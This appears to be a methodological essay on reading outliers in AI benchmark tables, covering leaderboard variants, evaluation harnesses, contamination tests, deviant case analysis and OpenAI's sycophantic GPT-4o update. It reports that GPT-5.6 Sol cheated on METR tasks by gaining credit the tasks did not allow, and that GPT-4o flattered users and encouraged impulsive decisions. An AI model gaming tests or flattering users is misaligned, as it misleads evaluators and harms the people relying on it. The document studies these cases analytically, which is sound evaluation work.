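A score can be accurate but belong to a different model from the one named in the table. This is a particular risk on leaderboards where developers submit their own models, such as LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where voters don't know which models wrote the two answers they are comparing. Its scores work like chess ratings. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, it should win this share of the votes between them:

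share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64% of the votes. A developer could gain that lead by tuning a version of its model to give the longer, friendlier answers that voters like, without improving its maths or coding.

The best-known case is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025. Meta's announcement gave an LMArena score of 1417, which put the model in second place. The score came from what Meta called an experimental chat version, which was different from the model people could download. When LMArena later tested the downloadable model, it ranked 32nd.

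Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants and denied training the models on test sets. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted LMArena's policy as expected and should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena also published a large sample of the votes and updated its rules.

This could happen even if every vote was counted correctly. The experimental version may well have earned its 1417, and a search for leaked questions would have found nothing, because voters wrote the questions. The score was misleading only when applied to the released model. In a table alone, a special submission looks much like contamination, since in both cases a model does unusually well on one test and not on others. Testing the released model on the same leaderboard reveals the difference.

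*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) described a wider problem with the same leaderboard. It reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants before the Llama 4 release, and that developers could choose which results to make public. Publishing only the best of many results biases the score upwards, as the section on noise explains. Chatbot Arena began as an academic project, and the paper suggested that the problems may have built up gradually through design choices and concessions to large developers.

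LMArena disputed the criticism, saying that it invites every developer to submit models and that a developer who submits fewer than another is not being treated unfairly. This is a better answer to the charge of unfairness than to the statistical objection. Even if every developer may submit 27 variants, the scores of those who do will be too high compared with those of developers who submit one.

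A milder form of selection can occur in tables that nobody is trying to influence. When a model has results from several evaluation settings, Ho and colleagues keep the highest. This is a reasonable way to estimate capability, but it favours models tested in many ways. The researchers do leave out SWE-bench Verified results from specialised agent scaffolds, partly because a model tuned for one benchmark could get an unrepresentative capability estimate.

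### The harness

GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, on the same day. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the AI has to discover the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that each developer designed for its own model. For Astra, this harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations to fit the context window.

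OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained why this could make such a difference, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so the figures don't show how much each setting contributed.

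OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion. The table shows the results for each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
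| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. When both harnesses use the same effort level, the gap between their scores ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to more than 80 at low effort.

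An evaluator with only the Standard results could still have noticed two odd signs. More reasoning usually helps on hard tasks, but Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort. The best score also came from the cheapest run, as we would expect if a model that plays badly wastes moves and reasoning. Neither sign proves that a harness is at fault, but each is a reason to read the logs before concluding that the model lacks an ability.

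ARC Prize doesn't regard either score as a mistake. The Standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. OpenAI recommends relying on tests that use the settings of its own products. Both positions are reasonable, but identical conditions don't affect all models equally. When a harness discards a model's earlier private reasoning, a model trained to build on that reasoning loses more than one trained to write everything down.

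Comparing scores from different harnesses creates false outliers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, as well as TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The difference in harness explains why the gap looked like 92 points, but it doesn't explain why Astra still scored 55 points higher than Sol on the same harness.

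Other models may gain as much from a different harness. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, up from an existing score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product and needs independent confirmation. If it is right, changing the harness raises Opus 5's score by about 70 points, roughly twice the 32.5-point gap between Opus 5 and Astra on the Standard harness.

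ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes between the two harnesses, which makes this error easy to avoid. Larger tables often don't make this distinction. Ho and colleagues note that the external results in their data generally come from different scaffolds for different models, even on the same benchmark. Some of their residuals must therefore reflect the harness, and others may reflect the provider that served the model.

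### Scoring rules

Evaluators can also get very different results from a single set of runs, depending on how they score them. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, found this when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated in some runs, meaning that it gained credit in ways the task did not allow. METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. It published three estimates:

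| How METR counted cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The estimates differ so much because of how METR calculates the horizon. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, this length is greater than that of any task in the suite, and a small change in the success rate changes it a lot.

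Another model's results give a rough idea of how much Sol's success rate would have to change to raise its horizon from 11.3 to 270 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source that draws on METR's data, lists a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If Sol's curve had the same slope, its success rate on eight-hour tasks would be 55% at the lower horizon and 89% at the higher one. Reclassifying about a third of the runs on the longest tasks would then be enough to multiply the horizon by 24.

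Each rule also has its own bias. Counting a cheating run as a failure underestimates a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it may not have. Leaving out the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so that estimate is barely informative.

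The choice of rule changes Sol's rank. Transformer points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises by 3.69 for each unit on their general capability scale, with an R² of 0.85. On that basis, 11.3 and 270 hours are 0.86 units apart, or about a year and a half of frontier progress. This is only a rough guide, because it applies their formula well beyond the range of models they used to fit it.

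METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on other benchmark scores OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend. That seems a sensible way to judge safety when the main test has failed. But if METR used the trend to decide how capable Sol is, nobody can use Sol as evidence that the trend has continued.

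A scoring rule produces an outlier only when it affects one model much more than the others. For a model that almost never cheats, the three rules would give nearly the same horizon. METR adds that the test's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so part of Sol's unusual result may come from the test.

No later measurement seems to have settled the matter. Metavert found on 6 October 2026 that the last logged update to METR's time-horizons page was dated 8 May, before the Sol evaluation. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure some models late or skip them.

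A scoring problem that affects all models equally produces no outliers. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks such as METR's favour tidy tasks because software has to be able to mark each attempt as a success or a failure. If he is right, every model's time horizon overstates what it can do in messier real work. But all the models could still fall close to the trend, so their residuals would not reveal the problem.

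### Tests across many models

If faults like these were common, they should show up when analysts compare many models at once. Two large studies used such comparisons to look for signs of benchmark gaming or contamination, and neither found a clear effect.

Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability separately from nine "optimized-for" benchmarks and ten others. They counted a benchmark as optimized-for if at least one of eight major developers had ever published a result on it. To put the two estimates on the same scale, they included one benchmark in both sets, and they repeated the comparison with different shared benchmarks.

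Estimated capabilities were on average 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for set, which is about 4.5 percentage points on a benchmark with a slope of 1.5 and scores near 50%. The paper describes the gap as a sixth of a year's progress, but at its headline rate of 0.55 units a year, the gap is about 0.22 years, or two and a half months. A sixth would be about right at the faster rate of 0.689 units a year that the paper estimates for the period after April 2024.

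To see whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks at random and measured the gap between the two halves. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the shared benchmark, and averaged 0.22. The result is therefore not statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero. Judging by those p-values, the gap would probably have had to reach 0.2 to 0.25 units, or roughly four to six months of progress, to be significant in this test.

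The test also has limitations. Ho and colleagues used only benchmarks from 2024 or later because the unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder. This made the two sets more comparable but excluded older tests such as GSM8k, which have had the most time to leak. The definition of "optimized-for" is also broad. The label applies to a benchmark for every model in the table even if only one developer ever reported it, so the comparison mixes models that developers tuned for a benchmark with models whose developers may have ignored it.

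Zhang and colleagues, whose capability boundaries appeared earlier, used the release date of a test instead. AIME 2025 is an American school mathematics competition whose questions became public on 6 February 2025, so models released before then could not have trained on them. Zhang and colleagues predicted each model's AIME score from its score on MATH-500, an older maths test, and allowed for a shift among the later models:

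logit(AIME) = α + β logit(MATH-500) + γ × (1 if released after 6 February 2025, otherwise 0)

The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)). A positive γ means later models did better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict, as they would if some had trained on the questions. Across 90 models, γ was positive but not significant (p = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues say they can't rule out modest contamination.

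Other differences between the older and newer models could have affected γ in either direction. If new training methods helped more with competition problems than with MATH-500, γ would be positive without any contamination. If newer models had seen more of MATH-500 than older ones, their predicted AIME scores would be too high, which would hide contamination of AIME. MATH-500 is older than all 90 models, so the test can't check whether newer models had seen more of it.

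Even a perfect version of either test could miss one badly contaminated model. Suppose an analyst compares 45 models released before a benchmark with 45 released after it, and scores normally vary by about 10 points around their predicted values. One of the later models has memorised many of the answers, which adds 30 points to its score. Its residual would typically be about three times the normal error, so an analyst checking models individually would probably notice it. But it raises the average of the 45 later models by only 0.7 points, while the standard error of the difference between the two groups is 2.1 points. About seven of the 45 models would need the same inflation to shift the average by two standard errors.

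The test that Ho and colleagues used dilutes such a case by averaging over benchmarks and then over models. If memorised answers raised a model's score from 50% to 80% on one benchmark with a slope of 1.5, that benchmark alone would overstate the model's capability by 0.92 units. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the error would be about 0.1 units, and averaged again over 50 models, it would be 0.002. The results on the altered school maths questions show the same dilution on a smaller scale. The six models listed above made 1.3% more logical errors on average, but the figure for Gemma 2 2B was 6%.

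Finding a single contaminated model requires a test that examines each model separately. *ConStat* (2024) does this by comparing a model's result on a benchmark with its performance on similar questions, using other models as a reference. Qwen 1.5 72B, a chat model, scored 86% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. *ConStat* estimated that contamination had inflated this score by 8.2 points, with a lower 95% bound of 6.1. For Yi-34B, which scored almost the same, the estimate was 4.0 points, with a lower bound of 1.9.

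These findings don't contradict the two aggregate results. HellaSwag dates from 2019, so the comparison by Ho and colleagues excluded it, and neither aggregate test was designed to single out individual models. The aggregate results suggest that gaming has not greatly distorted the recent trend, which makes the trend more useful for calculating expected scores. However, they provide little evidence that a model scoring 30 points above the trend did so without gaming.

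## Outliers as cases to study in depth

Tests that average over many models can easily miss a fault in one of them. In deviant case analysis, an analyst instead picks one result that the general explanation fails to predict and studies in detail how it came about, to correct or limit that explanation. This takes far more work than rerunning a test, so it is mainly worth doing for results that reappear on a rerun.

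### Two early studies of exceptions

In the 1940s, social researchers usually treated exceptions to their findings as an embarrassment. *The Analysis of Deviant Cases in Communications Research* (Kendall and Wolf, 1949) argued that studying exceptions can make predictions more accurate. An exception may reveal a factor that the researchers overlooked or show that they measured a known factor badly.

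Outliers revealed both a missing explanation and a misclassification in a study of Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which about a third of listeners mistook for news. The researchers expected people who tuned in at the beginning to know from the opening announcements that it was a play, but about 15% of them still thought it was news. Some had grown used to news bulletins interrupting programmes during the Munich crisis a month earlier, which the researchers hadn't considered. Others had ignored the opening because they habitually ignored commercials. The theory still held for this second group, but the researchers needed to count them as latecomers.

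Azure's low score with gpt-oss-120b had a similar cause. The reasoning effort that testers requested was a poor measure of how much reasoning the model did.

Exceptions can also help to choose between explanations. The sociologist Robert Merton predicted that people with close relatives in the armed forces would respond most to a wartime radio appeal about soldiers' sacrifices. Most did, but the reason might have been either anxiety about their relatives or better knowledge of the army's need for equipment. The exceptions had relatives who were in no immediate danger, which favours the first explanation.

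Kendall and Wolf's own example is a study of 160 white, non-Jewish, working-class men who looked at three cartoons mocking a bigot called Mr. Biggott. To understand the cartoons, a man had to see that they were about prejudice and that they ridiculed it. Only 36% did, and a third of the men thought the cartoons were meant to stir up prejudice. A man's own prejudice and his awareness of prejudice as a social problem both predicted whether he would understand.

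| Group | Understood | Misunderstood | Share who misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced and unaware | 21 | 68 | 76% |
| Prejudiced and aware, or unprejudiced and unaware | 28 | 31 | 53% |
| Unprejudiced and aware | 8 | 3 | 27% |

According to the theory, prejudiced men at first identified with Mr. Biggott and briefly realised that the cartoons mocked people like them. They then became so absorbed in finding ways they differed from him that they lost this understanding. The 21 prejudiced and unaware men who understood the cartoons were therefore exceptions, and Kendall and Wolf went back to their interviews.

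Some of the 21 felt no shame about their prejudices, so the cartoons didn't threaten them. Others, like an Irish American who saw Mr. Biggott sneer at the name Kelly, stopped identifying with him before they could lose the point of the cartoons. Mr. Biggott reminded a few young men of their fathers, and they enjoyed seeing him attacked. These explanations accounted for 18 of the 21.

The statistical support for the new factors is weak. A third of the 21 men were at ease when interviewers probed their prejudices, compared with 18% of the 68 who misunderstood. That is 7 men compared with about 12, so the difference could be due to chance. With several explanations to choose from, it is also easy to find one that fits each of the 18 men. Kendall and Wolf accepted that researchers would have to check the new factors on new cases.

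They also suspected that one of the three unprejudiced, aware men who misunderstood was not really an exception. He praised Jews so insistently that they wondered if he was hiding a prejudice, though they called this reading suggestive rather than conclusive. Reclassifying an exception is the easiest way to protect a theory, so a researcher needs a reason to do it besides the fact that it doesn't fit.

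Lipset, Trow and Coleman studied a whole organisation as an exception to a theory in *Union Democracy* (1956). The sociologist Robert Michels had argued in 1911 that large organisations come under the control of a small group of leaders, even if their rules are democratic. The International Typographical Union, a North American printers' union, did not fit this "iron law of oligarchy" because two organised parties competed for its offices and sitting leaders often lost.

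In most unions, officials have much more status than members and control the channels through which opponents might organise. Printers had relatively high pay and status, so an official who lost an election had less to fear from going back to the print shop. Printers also spent much of their leisure time together and ran many clubs, which gave members political experience outside the leaders' control. Lipset, Trow and Coleman concluded that Michels's law depends on conditions that the printers' union happened to lack, and they doubted that many other organisations would escape it.

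### From a residual to an explanation

Kendall and Wolf point out that no specific technique belongs to deviant case analysis. Their practice, combined with later work on method, suggests this sequence:

1. State the general explanation and the panel of cases it covers.
2. Choose a case by its residual.
3. Check that the measurement is sound.
4. Trace how the outcome came about.
5. Compare the case with a similar one that fits the trend.
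6. Propose a missing factor, or a limit to the general explanation.
7. Test the proposal on other cases.

*Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Seawright and Gerring, 2008) defines a case's deviance as the absolute size of its residual. It distinguishes deviant cases from extreme and influential ones, using countries' wealth and democracy scores in 1995 as an example. Qatar and Saudi Arabia had the most extreme democracy scores, −10 on a scale from −10 to +10. Eight countries, including Cuba and Singapore, were deviant because their scores differed by more than 10 points from what their wealth predicted. Nepal had by far the most influence on the fitted curve, as measured by Cook's distance.

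An analyst who wants to find a missing cause should start with a country like Singapore. Similarly, the AI model with the lowest safety score in a table may score close to its expected value, while a model with a middling score may be far from its own.

All eight deviant countries were less democratic than the model predicted. Seawright and Gerring suggest that such lopsided residuals may mean the model is incomplete, so it makes sense to look for something the eight have in common before studying one of them alone.

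A case is deviant only relative to a particular trend, so changing the trend can change which cases are deviant, as with GPT-5.5 Instant. The residual must also be unusually large for that trend. Model M's residual of 13.4 points is a common size, so it would be a poor reason for an in-depth investigation.

The ideal comparison case for step 5 matches the deviant case on every background factor but differs in the outcome and the suspected cause. Exact matches are rarely possible with countries, and Seawright and Gerring recommend statistical matching to find close ones. AI researchers can sometimes find closer matches, because developers often train several models from the same base model, and these models share exactly the same pre-training.

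If the case study suggests a missing factor, the analyst can add it to the trend and refit the whole panel. The deviant case should then move closer to its expected value, but as with an added dimension, the main test is whether other models that share the factor do too.

Lieberman's influential 2005 article on nested analysis explains how to combine regression with case studies. The analyst first fits a regression to many cases, then uses the results to select a few for close study. *Taking Causal Heterogeneity Seriously* (Hertog 2021) summarises the usual advice in this literature, which is to study cases close to the trend to learn how a known cause produces its effect, and cases far from it to find measurement errors and missing factors. An evaluator who wanted to know how reinforcement learning usually affects sycophancy would therefore choose a model with a score close to the trend.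 If the case study doesn't support the hypothesis, Lieberman's method leaves the analyst to judge whether the case is odd or the hypothesis is wrong.

### Objections from other methodologists

Choosing cases by their outcomes can make an important cause look weak. *Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney, 1996) illustrates this with a plot in which the outcome rises by 0.77 for each unit of the cause. Among only the cases with an outcome of at least 120, on a scale that goes up to 200, the slope falls to 0.18. A case with little of the cause can reach 120 only if something else raises its outcome, so the selected cases are largely those in which other factors mattered.

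Similarly, someone who studied only the models with the highest rates of harmful behaviour would underestimate the general causes of harmful behaviour, and would probably find something special about each model. Learning more about those models would not remove the bias, because they would still be an unrepresentative group.

Collier and Mahoney think that case studies carry a further risk, which they call "complexification based on extreme cases". Researchers who look closely at extreme cases are good at finding unusual causes, and may assume that these causes matter everywhere. Collier and Mahoney suspect that Michael Porter's book on industrial competitiveness has this problem. Porter studied ten nations that were all competitive or quickly becoming so, and concluded that each nation's issues were unique.

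Selecting by residual has the same problem. A residual is the part of the outcome that the known causes leave unexplained, so a set of models with large residuals is useless for estimating how strong those causes are. But deviant case analysis takes the trend from the full panel and uses the deviant case only to find a hypothesis. Collier and Mahoney themselves defend case studies for this purpose, and say that when little is known about an outcome, close study of one or two examples may achieve more than a broad comparison. They also recommend including contrasting cases, as step 5 does.

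Hertog's objection is harder to answer because it applies to the hypothesis itself. A cause can have an unusually strong or weak effect in one case for reasons unique to it. For example, more education tends to raise economic growth, but academic training might undermine a productive tradition of craftsmanship in one country. Hertog distinguishes this variation in the cause's effect from background error, which comes from unrelated influences such as the weather. A residual is the sum of the two, and a regression can't separate them.

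He simulated 10,000 cases in which the two parts varied equally and the total error had a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how far the effect of the cause typically differed from its usual size.

| Distance from the trend, in standard deviations | Average departure of the effect from normal |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.51 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.73 |
| More than 2 | 1.18 |

The effect ranged from −1.5 to +1.5 in these units, so a departure of 1.18 is large. Even cases close to the trend were often unrepresentative, with an average departure of 0.41. In cases more than two standard deviations from the trend, the unusual effect explained only about half of the residual, and unrelated influences in the same direction explained the rest. Hertog acknowledges that the equal split is an arbitrary assumption, but it is probably true more widely that a very large residual often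 has more than one cause. An investigator who finds one plausible cause should therefore keep looking for others.

Hertog also recommends different cases for different purposes. A researcher who already has a hypothesis about how a cause works should choose a case with a stronger outcome than predicted, because the cause is less likely to have been suppressed there. In the simulation, the effect fell short by at least 0.71 in 82% of the extreme cases with weaker outcomes than predicted, and in none of those with stronger outcomes. A case with a strong outcome is riskier for a researcher with no hypothesis, who may mistake something peculiar to that case for a general mechanism. Comparing pairs of cases reduces this risk.

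Part of Hertog's difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened to the same country with less education. AI developers, by contrast, can retrain a model without the suspected cause and compare the two versions, although this is expensive for large models and outsiders usually can't do it.

Researchers also disagree about which cases are most informative. Seawright (2016), in *The Case for Selecting Cases That Are Deviant or Extreme*, compared selection methods using statistical modelling and simulation. He found that deviant cases and cases with extreme values of the main suspected cause are best for most kinds of discovery. On this view, an evaluator who suspects that reinforcement learning makes models cheat should study the model that received the most reinforcement learning, even if its cheating rate is on trend.

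Seawright considers typical cases, extreme outcomes and closely matched pairs much less valuable for discovery than other methodologists have thought. His low rating of matched pairs applies to using them to choose what to study. It doesn't count against step 5, where the analyst has already chosen a deviant case and needs something to compare it with.

### Unexpectedly good cases

Most of the anomalies that evaluators investigate are problems, but a model that does unexpectedly well may be more useful to study, because other developers might be able to copy whatever made it better. Researchers in health and economic development call this kind of unexpected success positive deviance. Cammett, in *Positive Deviance Cases*, requires more than a large positive residual. The good performance must also last and occur where good results are uncommon.

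Cammett describes a four-step method that Bradley and colleagues proposed for health care in 2009. Researchers identify organisations with consistently high performance, study them closely to form hypotheses, test the hypotheses on a larger representative sample, and only then spread the successful practices. A World Bank project in Jordan followed much of this sequence, using findings from in-depth studies of high-performing public health centres to design a nationally representative survey.

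The larger sample is essential because a practice found in every successful clinic may be just as common in the others. Cammett also warns that quality has several dimensions, and an organisation may excel in one and be ordinary in another. Publicity is also a problem. Moroccan officials hesitated to identify high-performing health centres in a World Bank report because they feared other centres would resent it.

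OpenAI's o3 looks like a candidate for close study because it had the lowest score on PropensityBench under pressure. But its score rose steeply when the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name, though it remained lower than the scores of the other OpenAI and Google models in the earlier table. Before trying to copy o3's training, a developer would need to know how much of its restraint depended on the wording of the test.

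### Why Gemma writes as if distressed

*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) applied similar reasoning to Google's Gemma models, which tend to produce distress-like text. The term describes what the models write and implies nothing about whether they feel anything. The paper examined whether the behaviour came from pre-training or from post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant.

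They compared base and assistant versions of Gemma 27B, Qwen 32B and OLMo 32B. Pre-training would be the likely source if Gemma's base version were already as emotional as its assistant version, and post-training if the assistant version were much more emotional. Qwen and OLMo are the similar cases in step 5. The researchers needed them to tell whether post-training makes models in general more emotional or whether Gemma's post-training was different.

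Base models don't reliably respond to a chat message, so to make the comparison fair, the researchers gave all six versions the same reply openings. Each version wrote 50 continuations for every combination of opening and prompt, and an automated judge scored only the new text for emotional expression. The researchers found that post-training amplifies distress in Gemma.

Starting every model from the same text makes the comparison fairer, but it measures how a model continues a reply that someone else has begun, which may differ from how often the model would begin such a reply itself. The finding also covers all of post-training, which can include several methods and many datasets. To learn more, the researchers would need checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training.

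Few developers release checkpoints from each stage of post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied six base models from four developers and found complete sets for only three, two from the OLMo family and one from Apertus. These developers also disclose their training data. OLMo 3 7B is particularly useful because its developers post-trained the same base model in three ways: for explicit reasoning, for conversation, and with reinforcement learning alone.

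*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used OLMo 2 checkpoints to trace another failure. Assistant models get the proportions wrong when asked to choose at random with stated probabilities. The paper measures the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the intended and actual probabilities. A model that should choose heads half the time but chooses it 80% of the time has an error of 0.3.

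| OLMo 2 checkpoint | Average error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) | 0.321 |
| After direct preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 0.442 |

Each stage made the failure worse, so there is no single faulty stage to repair. The first two stages account for about 85% of the total increase, so an investigator would start there. Assistant versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models were also worse than their base versions, so the failure is a general effect of this kind of training, not an anomaly of OLMo. If the error had jumped at one stage in OLMo alone, the data from that stage would have been the likely cause.

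In similar work on sycophancy, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) located two groups of attention heads (small components that move information between words) in the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B. One group carries the user's stated opinion, and the other retrieves the answer. Both groups were already present in the base model. Post-training amplified the heads that carry the user's opinion but barely changed the heads that retrieve the answer, whose ten strongest had an average effect of about 0.12 in both versions. The evidence comes from one fairly small model, but it suggests that post-training can make a model sycophantic by strengthening a mechanism it already has.

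Pre-training doesn't determine which questions a model will give way on. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compared models with the same base but different post-training. It tried to predict which moral and factual questions each finished model would change its answer to when a user disagreed. The model's own checkpoint after direct preference optimisation was the best predictor. A sibling model with the same base was much worse, and the base model was worst. An outsider trying to explain one unusually sycophantic model would therefore learn more from its post-training checkpoints than from its base model.

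### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the system prompt that night to reduce these behaviours and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

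A table of OpenAI's test results would not have shown an outlier. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally did well on offline tests of areas such as maths, coding and chat. In an A/B test, where some users get the new version and others the old one, those who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

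The case was deviant relative to the assumption that an update will be good for users if it scores well and they like it. Approval was supposed to indicate quality, just as tuning in on time was supposed to indicate hearing the announcements. In this case approval overstated quality, which was predictable because flattery can raise approval while making answers worse. A larger A/B test would only have measured approval more precisely.

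OpenAI traced the likely cause to how it trained the model. In reinforcement learning, it scores a model's answers using several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

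Suppose, for example, that the primary signal rates an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users rate the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points higher overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. The ratings are the same in both cases, but the second set of weights pushes the model towards flattery during training.

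Besides the user ratings, the update included new work on memory and fresher data. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that the changes may have contributed to the problem in combination. It found that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. Hertog's simulation leads us to expect cases like this, in which several influences act in the same direction.

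The similar case for comparison is the previous version of GPT-4o. Going back to it removed the whole update at once, so the comparison points to the update but not to any particular part of it. OpenAI could test the parts separately by retraining the model with one change left out at a time, but its account, which it called an early assessment, doesn't report such a test. The reward-signal explanation is plausible and comes from people with access to the training records, but it remains a hypothesis.

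OpenAI's conclusion about its testers has a similar weakness. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, their doubts were a hint of something important, and it promised to let such judgements block future launches. But its account covers only the launch that went wrong. If testers also said that most harmless updates felt slightly off, their warning carried little information. Collier and Mahoney's advice about contrasting cases implies that OpenAI would need to compare the warning with testers' comments on earlier updates.

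OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. This change has a better basis, because it doesn't depend on knowing which part of the update was responsible. The evaluations should catch another update with the same problem, whether the cause is user ratings, memory or something else.

### What outsiders can trace

Outsiders could compare the update's behaviour with OpenAI's stated aims. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the sycophancy clearly went against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Explaining the behaviour was much harder. Fortune also reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt and compared it with the one in use after the rollback. But OpenAI had edited the prompt on the Sunday night to reduce the sycophancy,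 so a difference between the two prompts might have been part of the fix rather than the cause.

Transcripts can show when a behaviour begins and what triggers it, and anyone who uses a model can save them. They are less useful for finding causes, because similar flattery, for example, could come from a system prompt, a reward signal or the user's stored memories. Some developers also hide their models' reasoning, and even visible reasoning may not accurately show how the model reached an answer.

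With open weights, researchers can inspect a model's internals, control its system prompt and often compare it with its base version. The Gemma study, however, had to use Qwen 2.5 because no base version of Qwen 3 32B was available. Open weights also don't reveal the training data or the rewards. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that Llama and Qwen assistants were more willing than their base versions to let personal preference override cultural norms. The models' documentation describes training for helpful dialogue, which could explain the change, but it doesn't give the full post-training data or the reward criteria, so the paper treats the link as a correlation.

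Outsiders studying a closed model such as GPT-4o don't have its weights or checkpoints, and they can't retrain it without the suspected cause. They also can't count on the model staying available. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished, and from then on anyone studying its behaviour in ChatGPT had to rely on saved conversations.

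## Outliers as noise, and explanations that overfit

Large tables contain large residuals by chance, even when every score is sound and no model has an unusual ability. An investigator who starts a case study from the largest residual may therefore spend weeks trying to explain random variation.

### Counting false alarms

If the 1,324 residuals in the table that Ho and colleagues fitted were random draws from one normal distribution, about 60 of them (4.6%) would fall more than two standard deviations from the mean, and 3 or 4 (0.27%) would fall more than three. With a typical miss of 10 points, three standard deviations is 30 points, and there would be only about a 3% chance of finding no residual that large. Benchmark residuals probably have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so the real counts should be higher.

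Thoroughly tested models produce the most false alarms. The chance of at least one residual beyond two standard deviations is 17% for a model with four scores and 61% for a model with 20.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm in the whole table. The analyst divides the acceptable chance by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 1,324 = 0.000038, and flags only residuals less probable than that. If the residuals are normally distributed, the threshold is about 4.1 standard deviations, or 41 points. A threshold this high misses more real faults. The last column below gives the chance of flagging a score that a real fault has shifted by 30 points, in addition to the usual scatter with a standard deviation of 10 points.

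| Threshold, in standard deviations | False alarms expected among 1,324 scores | Chance of flagging the faulty score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 84% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 50% |
| 4.1 | 0.05 | 13% |

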